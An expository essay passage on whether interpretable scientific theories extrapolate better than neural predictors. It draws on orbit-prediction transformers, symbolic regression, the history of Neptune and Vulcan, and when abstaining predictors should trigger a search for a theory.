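Weather centres keep running physics models partly because the equations should still hold in weather nobody has recorded, although the tests on record heat gave mixed results. Critics of opaque predictors often hope that in other fields, too, a theory people can read will predict well when calibration fails because the cases are new. Planetary orbits are a good test of this, because astronomers know the law behind them and can check whether a network has learned it.

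### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only to predict the next positions of planets. Its training data were ten million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

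Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a force. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their network had learned Newton's mechanics, in which a planet's future motion depends only on the masses involved and the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun. They created 100 small tasks, each requiring a different weighted sum of those quantities. For each task, they trained the network a little further on 100 examples and examined its answers for other orbits.

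The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, measures which cases the network treats alike. It doesn't score those answers as right or wrong, because many rules can fit 100 examples. A network that organised orbits by their Newtonian state would give nearly the same answer for two planets in nearly the same state, across tasks. This network often gave different answers for such planets, and it gave similar answers for planets in very different states.

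The team then tested whether the network could predict the force itself. For the real solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest badly. For a larger test, they trained it on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for new ones. Symbolic regression is a computer search that combines operations such as addition, multiplication and sines into a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between the two masses. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. When the team replaced the network with a simple method that received the true state and copied the nearest known cases, the search found Newton's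 law all five times.

The comparison was a little unfair to the network. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so no network could work out the mass from the orbit, while the simple method received it directly. But in the larger test, the team gave the network two known forces from every system, which should have helped. For the real solar system, they also rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered, and the network still failed.

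The five strange formulas deserve less weight than the failure itself. A formula search always returns something, and we would expect it to return unrelated formulas if the network's answers followed no simple law, so the results don't show that the network was using five different laws of gravity.

The training data help explain the result. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated orbit was a perfect ellipse. For such orbits, Newton's law predicts nothing beyond Kepler's ellipses, so the network gained nothing by learning the law. The team saw something similar with the board game Othello, where a network kept as much information about the board as its original task required. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. But when the team trained one of these networks further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces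 in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

This counts against Zakharova's argument that AlphaFold contains a hidden principle of protein folding, since very accurate predictions are weak evidence of such a principle. It isn't a reason to distrust the network's predicted orbits, which were excellent for solar systems like those in its training data.

### What two positions were enough to produce

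Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins started out unrelated. Even after training, the best linear fit from those numbers to the true positions had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly will struggle to work out distances, which the law of gravity depends on.

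Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. Given 100 past positions, a network encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only roughly, at about 0.9. Given only the two most recent positions, it encoded the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 compared with 0.9.

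A little arithmetic shows why the restriction had this effect. With no force on it, a planet would cover the same distance in the same direction at every step, so its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. A force changes that:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions can get everything in this formula from its input except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it has to learn the acceleration. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that two are enough for Newton's law. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how much history to remove.

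The Newtonian network also predicted less accurately than the Keplerian one, which fitted ellipses, so anyone choosing between them by test score would have picked the latter. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out their errors, whereas stepping forward from two positions lets errors build up. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. Their method also doesn't show that the network used the force it encoded, and they could find the force only because they knew to look for it.

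So a general-purpose network can end up with something close to the right mechanism, at least when its designers know roughly what that mechanism is. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a protein or weather network resembles the network with two positions or the one with a hundred.

### Equations outside the range of their data

Building in more physics makes the law easier to find. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Its design assumed two of Newton's laws of motion, that acceleration is force divided by mass and that forces come in equal and opposite pairs. Symbolic regression on the forces the network had learned picked out Newton's law of gravity from more than 100 million candidate formulas. The formula predicted orbits better than the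 network it came from. Using it cut the average error in the bodies' estimated masses from 9.1% to 1.6%.

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison outside the training range. The team used a simulated universe with about 216,000 halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, and predicted how dense the matter around a halo is from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. They trained a network without the densest 20% of halos, extracted a formula from it, and tested both on the excluded halos. The network's average error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those used in training but much more accurate on the excluded ones, as defenders of legible theories would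 predict.

In most tests on artificial problems, legible formulas do predict better outside the range of the training data. *A Neural-Guided Dynamic Symbolic Network for Exploring Mathematical Expressions from Data* (2023) generated 256 points from 2sin(1.3*x*)cos(*x*) between −2 and 2, then tested several methods between −5 and 5. Its search found the right formula, which stayed accurate throughout, while an ordinary network got worse the further it went from the original range. *UniSymNet* (2025) reports a similar advantage for formulas on ranges twice as long as those in training.

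These problems favour formulas, because the researchers created the data with a short formula. Data from nature may not follow one. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of why formulas should extrapolate better, but it depends on a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be right. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) acknowledges that formula searches work well only with a few inputs, and a protein has hundreds of residues.

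A readable formula of the wrong kind can extrapolate badly. In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) fitted a polynomial, a sum of powers of time, to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling. The polynomial was very accurate over those 35 minutes but later predicted that the object would get colder than the room. A cooling object's temperature levels off, but the highest power in a polynomial eventually outweighs the rest and sends the curve sharply up or down.

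More data from the same range may not reveal that a formula is wrong. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of *x*² and *x*² + log *x*. At *x* = 1,000 the two differ by only 0.0007%, so slightly noisy measurements near that value can't tell them apart. At *x* = 0.1, however, they equal 0.01 and about −2.3.

Formula searches can also produce wild results by themselves. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, describe extreme predictions outside the training range as a known weakness of the most common kind of search. They tried adding artificial data from other models where real data were sparse, with mixed results. Earlier work had more success by accepting only formulas that obey known patterns, such as always rising with a particular input, but this requires knowledge of the phenomenon that the search was supposed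 to supply. Some of the formulas are also hardly legible. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) includes one whose denominator nests five functions, four of them hyperbolic.

Climate models provide a more realistic test because they have to estimate how much of each grid cell is covered by cloud. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) fitted networks, polynomials and formulas from symbolic regression to detailed simulations, then tested them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. None of them transferred well. The networks did best, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points of cloud cover. The polynomials were off by about 37 points, roughly twice the error from always predicting the average.

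The team then retuned each model on a little of the new data. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, calculated from the study's squared errors.

| | Retuned on one column of air at one moment | Retuned on 100 columns at all available times |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from symbolic regression | 12 | 8 |
| Networks with five or six inputs | 14 | 5 |
| Polynomial with six terms | 16 | 10 |

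The formula has only about 11 adjustable numbers, so a single column was enough to correct much of its error. With more data, the networks became more accurate than the formula. This supports using a short formula when new measurements are scarce, but not when there are none.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers had run into the limits of a legible theory by the 1840s, when Uranus was more than a sixtieth of a degree from where Newton's theory put it. That prediction rested on assumptions that anyone could list: the law of gravity, the masses and orbits of the known planets, the accuracy of old observations, and the absence of any other large body nearby. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each dropped the last assumption and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the place Le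 Verrier had given.

A network that fitted ellipses might have tracked Uranus by adjusting the ellipse as new positions came in. Its forecasts could have stayed good for years, and nobody would have had a reason to look for Neptune. But Le Verrier and Adams didn't rely on Newton's law alone. They also used an old numerical rule about the spacing of planets, which led them to place Neptune too far out. Le Verrier put it about 36 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and the true figure is 30.

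Mercury's orbit also didn't fit the theory. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and this point was moving faster than the theory predicted, by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century according to modern estimates. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist.

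In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. If it weakens with distance to the power 2 + *δ*, where *δ* is tiny, an orbit's closest point moves forward by about π*δ* radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so an exponent of 2.00000016 gives the missing 43 arcseconds. But the same exponent would shift the Moon's closest point by about 137 arcseconds per century, and studies of the Moon's motion soon ruled that out. Einstein explained Mercury's motion in 1915 with general relativity, which gives 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

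Newton's theory let Le Verrier narrow the source of an error to a few possibilities, much as Scorzato says a theory with few assumptions should, but not identify which one was responsible. The list of known planets was incomplete in the case of Uranus, while the law itself was inadequate for Mercury, and nothing in the equations distinguished the two cases. Le Verrier could calculate how much errors in the observations might affect a prediction, but the theory contained no probability that it was itself false. When he proposed Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, his only previous prediction of a missing planet had been correct.

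Formulas that computers find also carry no warning of their errors. NASA's planetary positions, which Lemos and colleagues used, take relativity into account, but over 30 years Mercury's excess precession comes to only about 13 arcseconds, far too little for their method to detect. The search therefore returned Newton's law of gravity, which physicists have known to be slightly wrong for more than a century, and its excellent fit to the data did not reveal the error.

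General relativity eventually gave Newton's theory an error bar. It implies that Newton's law is off by about one part in 40 million at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and by less further out. An engineer can now check whether that error matters for a particular spacecraft. Nobody has yet found a successor that does the same for general relativity.

### Three benefits of a theory

People who argue for legible theories often conflate three benefits: better extrapolation, a stated domain of validity, and answers to questions about interventions. A theory can provide one of these without the others.

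A formula that is easy to read doesn't necessarily extrapolate well. The polynomials for cooling and clouds were easier for a student to follow than the dark matter formula, but only the dark matter formula stayed accurate outside the data.

A theory with a stated domain of validity lets people work out where they shouldn't use it. The cloud formula has this benefit even though the networks beat it once they had enough data. The researchers saw from the formula that more humidity sometimes produced *less* cloud, which is physically wrong. This affected about 1% of cases, and they fixed it with one extra condition. Their network with 24 inputs had a similar fault above 95% humidity, which they thought would be hard to correct. They could also see that at extreme temperatures the formula makes the sky completely overcast or completely clear, depending on whether humidity is above about 60%.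 A user could turn that into a rule for abstaining before seeing a bad forecast, but such a rule covers only the faults that a reader can recognise.

Questions about interventions are about what would happen if somebody changed something. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law implies that Earth would swing in to a third of its present distance and that a year would last about 141 days. A network that predicts by continuing past ellipses would keep predicting the old orbit until new positions contradicted it. It could be perfectly calibrated on every recorded orbit and still be useless here, because the question is about an orbit outside the record.

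An equation doesn't automatically extrapolate better than a neural network. In *Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE* (2026), researchers simulated storms in five climates and tried to predict the speed of the fastest-rising air in each cloud. They trained networks on four climates and tested them on the fifth, holding out each climate in turn, including the coldest and warmest. With two inputs, the energy available to rising air and the average upward speed near the ground half an hour earlier, the networks had an R² of 0.45. Symbolic regression produced an equation with the same inputs and an R² of 0.47. The higher score isn't evidence that the equation extrapolates better, because the researchers had fitted its constants to all five climates.

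The equation contains a logarithm of the available energy, and replacing it with a square root lowered the R² only to 0.44. The two versions' predictions would differ widely in a much more energetic atmosphere, because multiplying a large energy by 100 multiplies its square root by ten but adds a fixed amount to its logarithm.

The researchers also don't know what the speed near the ground stands for. It may reflect wide columns of rising air, which lose less of their energy to the air around them, or it may only mark places where the air is unusually warm and moist. If the warmth and moisture matter instead, pushing ordinary air upwards faster would do little to strengthen a storm, whatever the equation predicts for the higher speed. This equation fits on one line, yet it has the same problem that London's pneumonia network had with asthma patients.

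## When should an abstention lead to a search for a theory?

A search for a theory can take years, and it may produce an equation like the one for rising air in storms, which is short but leaves the mechanism unclear. When a predictor abstains, its users usually have cheaper options. In all, they can:

- collect outcomes for similar cases and retrain the predictor
- send the case to a fallback, such as an experiment or a physics calculation
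- accept the gap and leave the case unanswered
- look for a theory that covers the case

Accepting the gap is often sensible. A laboratory choosing among a thousand compounds can skip the 50 its predictor is unsure about if missing a few good ones is acceptable, but a doctor can't skip a patient because a predictor is unsure. Retraining and fallbacks often go together, because a fallback's result can become a new training example.

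### Quantum calculations as a fallback

This can work well in molecular simulations. A simulation moves every atom a tiny distance at each step, so it has to recalculate the forces on them thousands of times. DFT, the standard quantum-mechanical method, can calculate these forces, but one calculation may take a minute even for a few dozen atoms.

Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, describe a program called FLARE that runs DFT only when a faster model is unsure. The model compares the surroundings of each atom with stored examples, and its epistemic uncertainty grows as the resemblance weakens. The program works as follows:

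1. Run DFT on the starting arrangement and fit the model to the forces on some of its atoms.
2. Use the model to predict the force on every atom, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. If all the uncertainties are below a threshold, move the atoms one step and return to step 2.
4. If any uncertainty is above the threshold, run DFT on the arrangement, add the forces on the most uncertain atoms to the training data, refit the model and continue.

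The model also estimates a "noise" level, the error that remains even for familiar arrangements. The team usually set the threshold at this level, but sometimes doubled it to save computing time.

In one test, FLARE simulated one nanosecond of an aluminium crystal with one atom missing. It ran most of its DFT calculations early on and none after the first 0.4 nanoseconds. The whole run took 68.8 hours, and the team estimates that using DFT at every step would have taken over 300 times as long, or more than two years. In another test, the team melted the crystal halfway through. FLARE had almost stopped using DFT by then, but it started again as soon as the atoms formed a liquid. It needed fewer than 100 DFT calculations in total.

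Jinnouchi, Karsai and Kresse (2019), in *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation*, used a similar method to calculate the melting points of five materials. Their program sets its own threshold from the uncertainties it finds just after each refit. It skipped more than 99% of the DFT calculations during training and cut the computing time more than 200-fold. Since the computing time includes the remaining DFT calculations, a 200-fold saving means the program ran DFT on at most about one step in 200.

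The fallback works as long as the uncertainty crosses the threshold at the right time. When Vandermause and colleagues severely distorted a crystal, their model's uncertainty was far below its actual error but still high enough to trigger DFT. An ensemble whose members all make the same wrong prediction would not trigger it.

*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviewed more than 70 studies and found that choosing DFT calculations in this way often cut the number needed for a single material by a factor of ten, but choosing them at random worked better in at least one case. It also points out that more DFT data can't correct errors in DFT itself, and that correcting them may require experimental measurements.

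DFT is a good fallback because physicists already have a theory of electrons and atoms. When the predictor abstains, they can run a slow calculation from that theory instead of looking for a new one.

### Deferring to a person

When a predictor abstains, the case often goes to a person. Chow's rule gives every abstention the same penalty, but a doctor may be excellent at some cases and poor at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore use records of an expert's past decisions to train a predictor together with a rule for when to defer to that expert. If all errors are equally bad and using the expert's time carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the predictor. If the predictor is 80% confident about two scans, it should defer on the one that doctors get right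 95% of the time but not on the one they get right 70% of the time.

Training a predictor together with its deferral rule can also improve the predictor. Suppose a simple classifier can't fit two groups of patients at once, and doctors diagnose the first group almost perfectly. If developers train the classifier alone, it may do badly on both groups. If they train it with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the second group and leave the first to the doctors.

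*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*, a 2026 benchmark, includes the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate in the decision to defer. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, an error costs 20 and a review costs 1. If the reviewer is wrong 4% of the time, deferring costs 1 + 20 × 4% = 1.8 on average, so the predictor should defer only when its own chance of error is above 9%, instead of 5%.

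The reviewer's error rate can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% late in the morning. If their accuracy on all scans matched these figures, a scan on which the predictor had a 22% chance of error should go to a radiologist early in the morning but not late. Mou and colleagues trained a deferral rule that tracks the expert's recent successes and failures, and it beat standard deferral rules in tests with simulated experts. The rule depends on knowing whether the expert was right, which a hospital may learn only much later or never.

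*READY or Not* (2026) points out that an abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a system is acceptable, because the result also depends on what happens to the deferred cases. If a case is too new for any expert to judge, deferring it only replaces the predictor's guess with a person's.

### Conditions that favour a theory

Five conditions make searching for a theory a better response to an abstention than the other responses. They are a proposal based only partly on published work.

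| Condition | Why it favours a theory | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions cluster in one region | One missing mechanism may explain most of them | Published work on clustered errors, extended to abstentions by inference |
| Abstentions persist as data grow | More examples aren't supplying what is missing | Inference from how misspecified models behave |
| The uncertainty is epistemic | There is something left to learn | A standard distinction, but its use here is an inference |
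| Outcomes come too late | Nobody can retrain the predictor in time | Inference from how retraining works |
| The questions concern interventions | Past records may not show what a new action would do | Published work on medical prediction |

*Where Is My Physics Wrong?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of clustering. Wang simulated an oscillator that obeyed a known law, except that an extra force acted when it was between 1.7 and 2.7 units from its centre. Wang's method fits the law only where the remaining errors look like noise, and flags the regions where the errors are larger. It then tries short combinations of candidate terms in those regions and tests the best one on data it hasn't used. It identified the missing term, the cube of the displacement, every time. Methods that fitted one correction everywhere also got the known part of the law wrong, with an average error of 0.43 in the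 spring's stiffness, compared with 0.002 for Wang's method.

A theory was easy to find in this case because the list of candidates included the right term and the known law held over most of the range. A cluster can also result from missing training data. FLARE's DFT calculations, for example, clustered when the aluminium melted because the model had no examples of the liquid, and a few dozen calculations supplied them.

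A cluster of abstentions that remains after retraining is stronger evidence that a mechanism is missing. Boltz-2's errors on unfamiliar drug complexes, for example, persisted despite its extra training data. Users can only check for persistence if the threshold stays fixed. FLARE's threshold rose when the aluminium melted, because the estimated noise rose, so the program accepted larger uncertainties than before. Abstentions can also disappear without the predictions improving, since a misspecified Bayesian model may stop abstaining as its posterior narrows, even though its errors stay the same size.

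A better theory can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty about when a radium atom will decay. But uncertainty that a model labels "noise" may not be aleatoric. In FLARE, much of the noise comes from simplifications, such as ignoring atoms beyond a certain distance. DFT gives essentially the same forces every time for the same arrangement of atoms, so this error comes from physics that the model leaves out. *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, a 2022 paper, describes methods for separating missing physics from randomness. One of its examples is the drag on a falling object. If a model ignores drag, its errors grow with the object's speed, while random measurement errors need not follow that pattern.

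Late outcomes matter, for example, when a predictor has to judge whether a new plastic seal will last 20 years. If it abstains on 200 seals a year, 4,000 cases will have built up before the first result arrives. A theory can shorten the wait. Many reactions speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate is proportional to e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the energy needed to start the reaction, *R* is a constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. If the seal fails through a reaction with an *E* of 80 kilojoules per mole, it ages about 45 times as fast at 65 °C as at 25 °C. A test of a little over five months at 65 °C can then replace one of 20 years at 25 °C. The result would be wrong if a different reaction took over at the higher temperature, so chemists also need to know how the seal fails.

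Predictions about interventions can fail even when a model's record is excellent. Suppose a model gives one group of patients a 30% chance of surviving with the usual treatment and another group an 80% chance. Doctors who see these scores stop treating the first group, and its survival falls to 10%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, although more patients have died because of its use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that such harm doesn't require extreme assumptions about the treatment. It also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it isn't useful for their decisions. In the example, the model would stay calibrated only if survival in the first group remained at 30%, which would mean withdrawing treatment had made no difference.

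*From algorithms to action* (2022) argues that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms don't solve this problem, because they don't supply the missing knowledge of causes. That knowledge need not be a theory. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends randomised trials comparing hospitals that use a model with hospitals that don't, and such a trial can show which policy works without explaining why. A theory is more valuable when there are too many interventions to test. Twenty drugs, for instance, form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

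### What a search is worth

Suppose a laboratory's predictor abstains 200 times a year, and each abstention costs 5,000 for an experiment. Over ten years that comes to 10 million. If a theory would remove 80% of the abstentions, finding it would save 8 million. With a 20% chance of success, the search is worth up to:

200 × 5,000 × 10 × 80% × 20% = 1.6 million

The five conditions matter partly because they change these numbers.

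| Change to the example | Value of the search |
|---|---|
| none | 1.6 million |
| the search takes three years, leaving seven years of savings | 1.12 million |
| retraining halves the number of abstentions every year | 0.32 million |
| the abstentions have ten equal and unrelated causes, and the theory covers one | 0.2 million |

The laboratory should also compare the search with its other options. If spending 300,000 on new measurements would almost certainly halve the abstentions, saving 5 million, the laboratory should take the measurements first. The search would then be worth only 0.8 million.

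The 20% is the least reliable number, because nobody has a record of similar searches to calibrate it against. The laboratory can instead calculate the minimum chance of success that would justify the search. If a search costs 500,000 and could save 8 million, it is worthwhile when that chance is above 6.25%, so people who disagree about whether the true figure is 10% or 30% can still agree to start.

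### Confident errors

A predictor doesn't abstain when it is confidently wrong, so a rule that starts a search for a theory only after abstentions would miss those errors. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) tested models that predict whether students will pass a course, and found that one kind of neural network made more confident errors than hesitant ones.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to find such errors by checking confident answers. In the paper's example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats can learn to go by colour alone, and will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. The method groups confident answers that have similar inputs and similar confidence, checks a few from each group, and then mostly checks the groups where it has found errors. It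 assumes that the errors cluster and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters.

Suppose a predictor has given 1,000 confident answers, which fall into 25 groups of 40. Half the answers in one group are wrong, and all the other answers are right. The overall error rate is only 2%, so 50 random checks have about a 36% chance of finding no errors. Checking two answers from each group also takes 50 checks, but lowers that chance to 24%. Grouping helps more after the first error is found, because ten more checks in the same group would find about five more errors, while ten more random checks would probably find none.

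Audits should therefore also be able to lead to a search for a theory, under the same conditions. The white dogs wouldn't justify one, since a few more photographs would solve the problem. The cost calculation should also include confident errors. If a confident error costs 20 times as much as an abstention, ten a year cost as much as 200 abstentions.

### Thresholds that hide the problem

Users choose the threshold, so they can reduce the number of abstentions without learning anything. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test that used a scale on which any value above 1 means the model is extrapolating. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 reduced the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397. The typical error in the forces hardly changed, but the largest error rose. The higher threshold may have been a good choice, but a laboratory that counted only abstentions would have mistaken the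 89% drop for an improvement in the model.

Some systems answer a preset share of cases, an approach that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls bounded abstention. If users keep resetting the threshold so that the predictor answers 98% of cases, the abstention rate will stay at 2% no matter how unfamiliar the cases become.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing abstention rates alongside accuracy for each type of problem. This would reveal a predictor that answers almost everything but is often wrong about one type. Basing the decision to search for a theory on the total loss from errors and abstentions would also help. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, removing the threshold would end the abstentions but more than double the total loss. The laboratory would still need audits to count the errors.

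### When there may be no compact law

Some subjects, perhaps including protein folding, may have no short theory. A method like Wang's can't find a mechanism that isn't on its list of candidates, so a failed search doesn't prove that no mechanism exists.

The theory only has to explain the cases on which the predictor abstains, so a search can succeed without finding a general law. In the earlier antibiotic example, discovering the resistance gene would be enough.

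Failed searches should also lower the estimated chance of success. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a useful theory exists, and each attempt has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first attempt then has a 20% chance of success, as in the cost calculation. If it fails, the chance that the theory exists falls to:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25%

A second attempt has a 12.5% chance of success and is worth 1 million, ignoring the savings lost in the meantime. If that fails too, a third attempt is worth about 570,000. Each attempt costs 800,000, so the laboratory should try twice, then stop and keep paying for the experiments.
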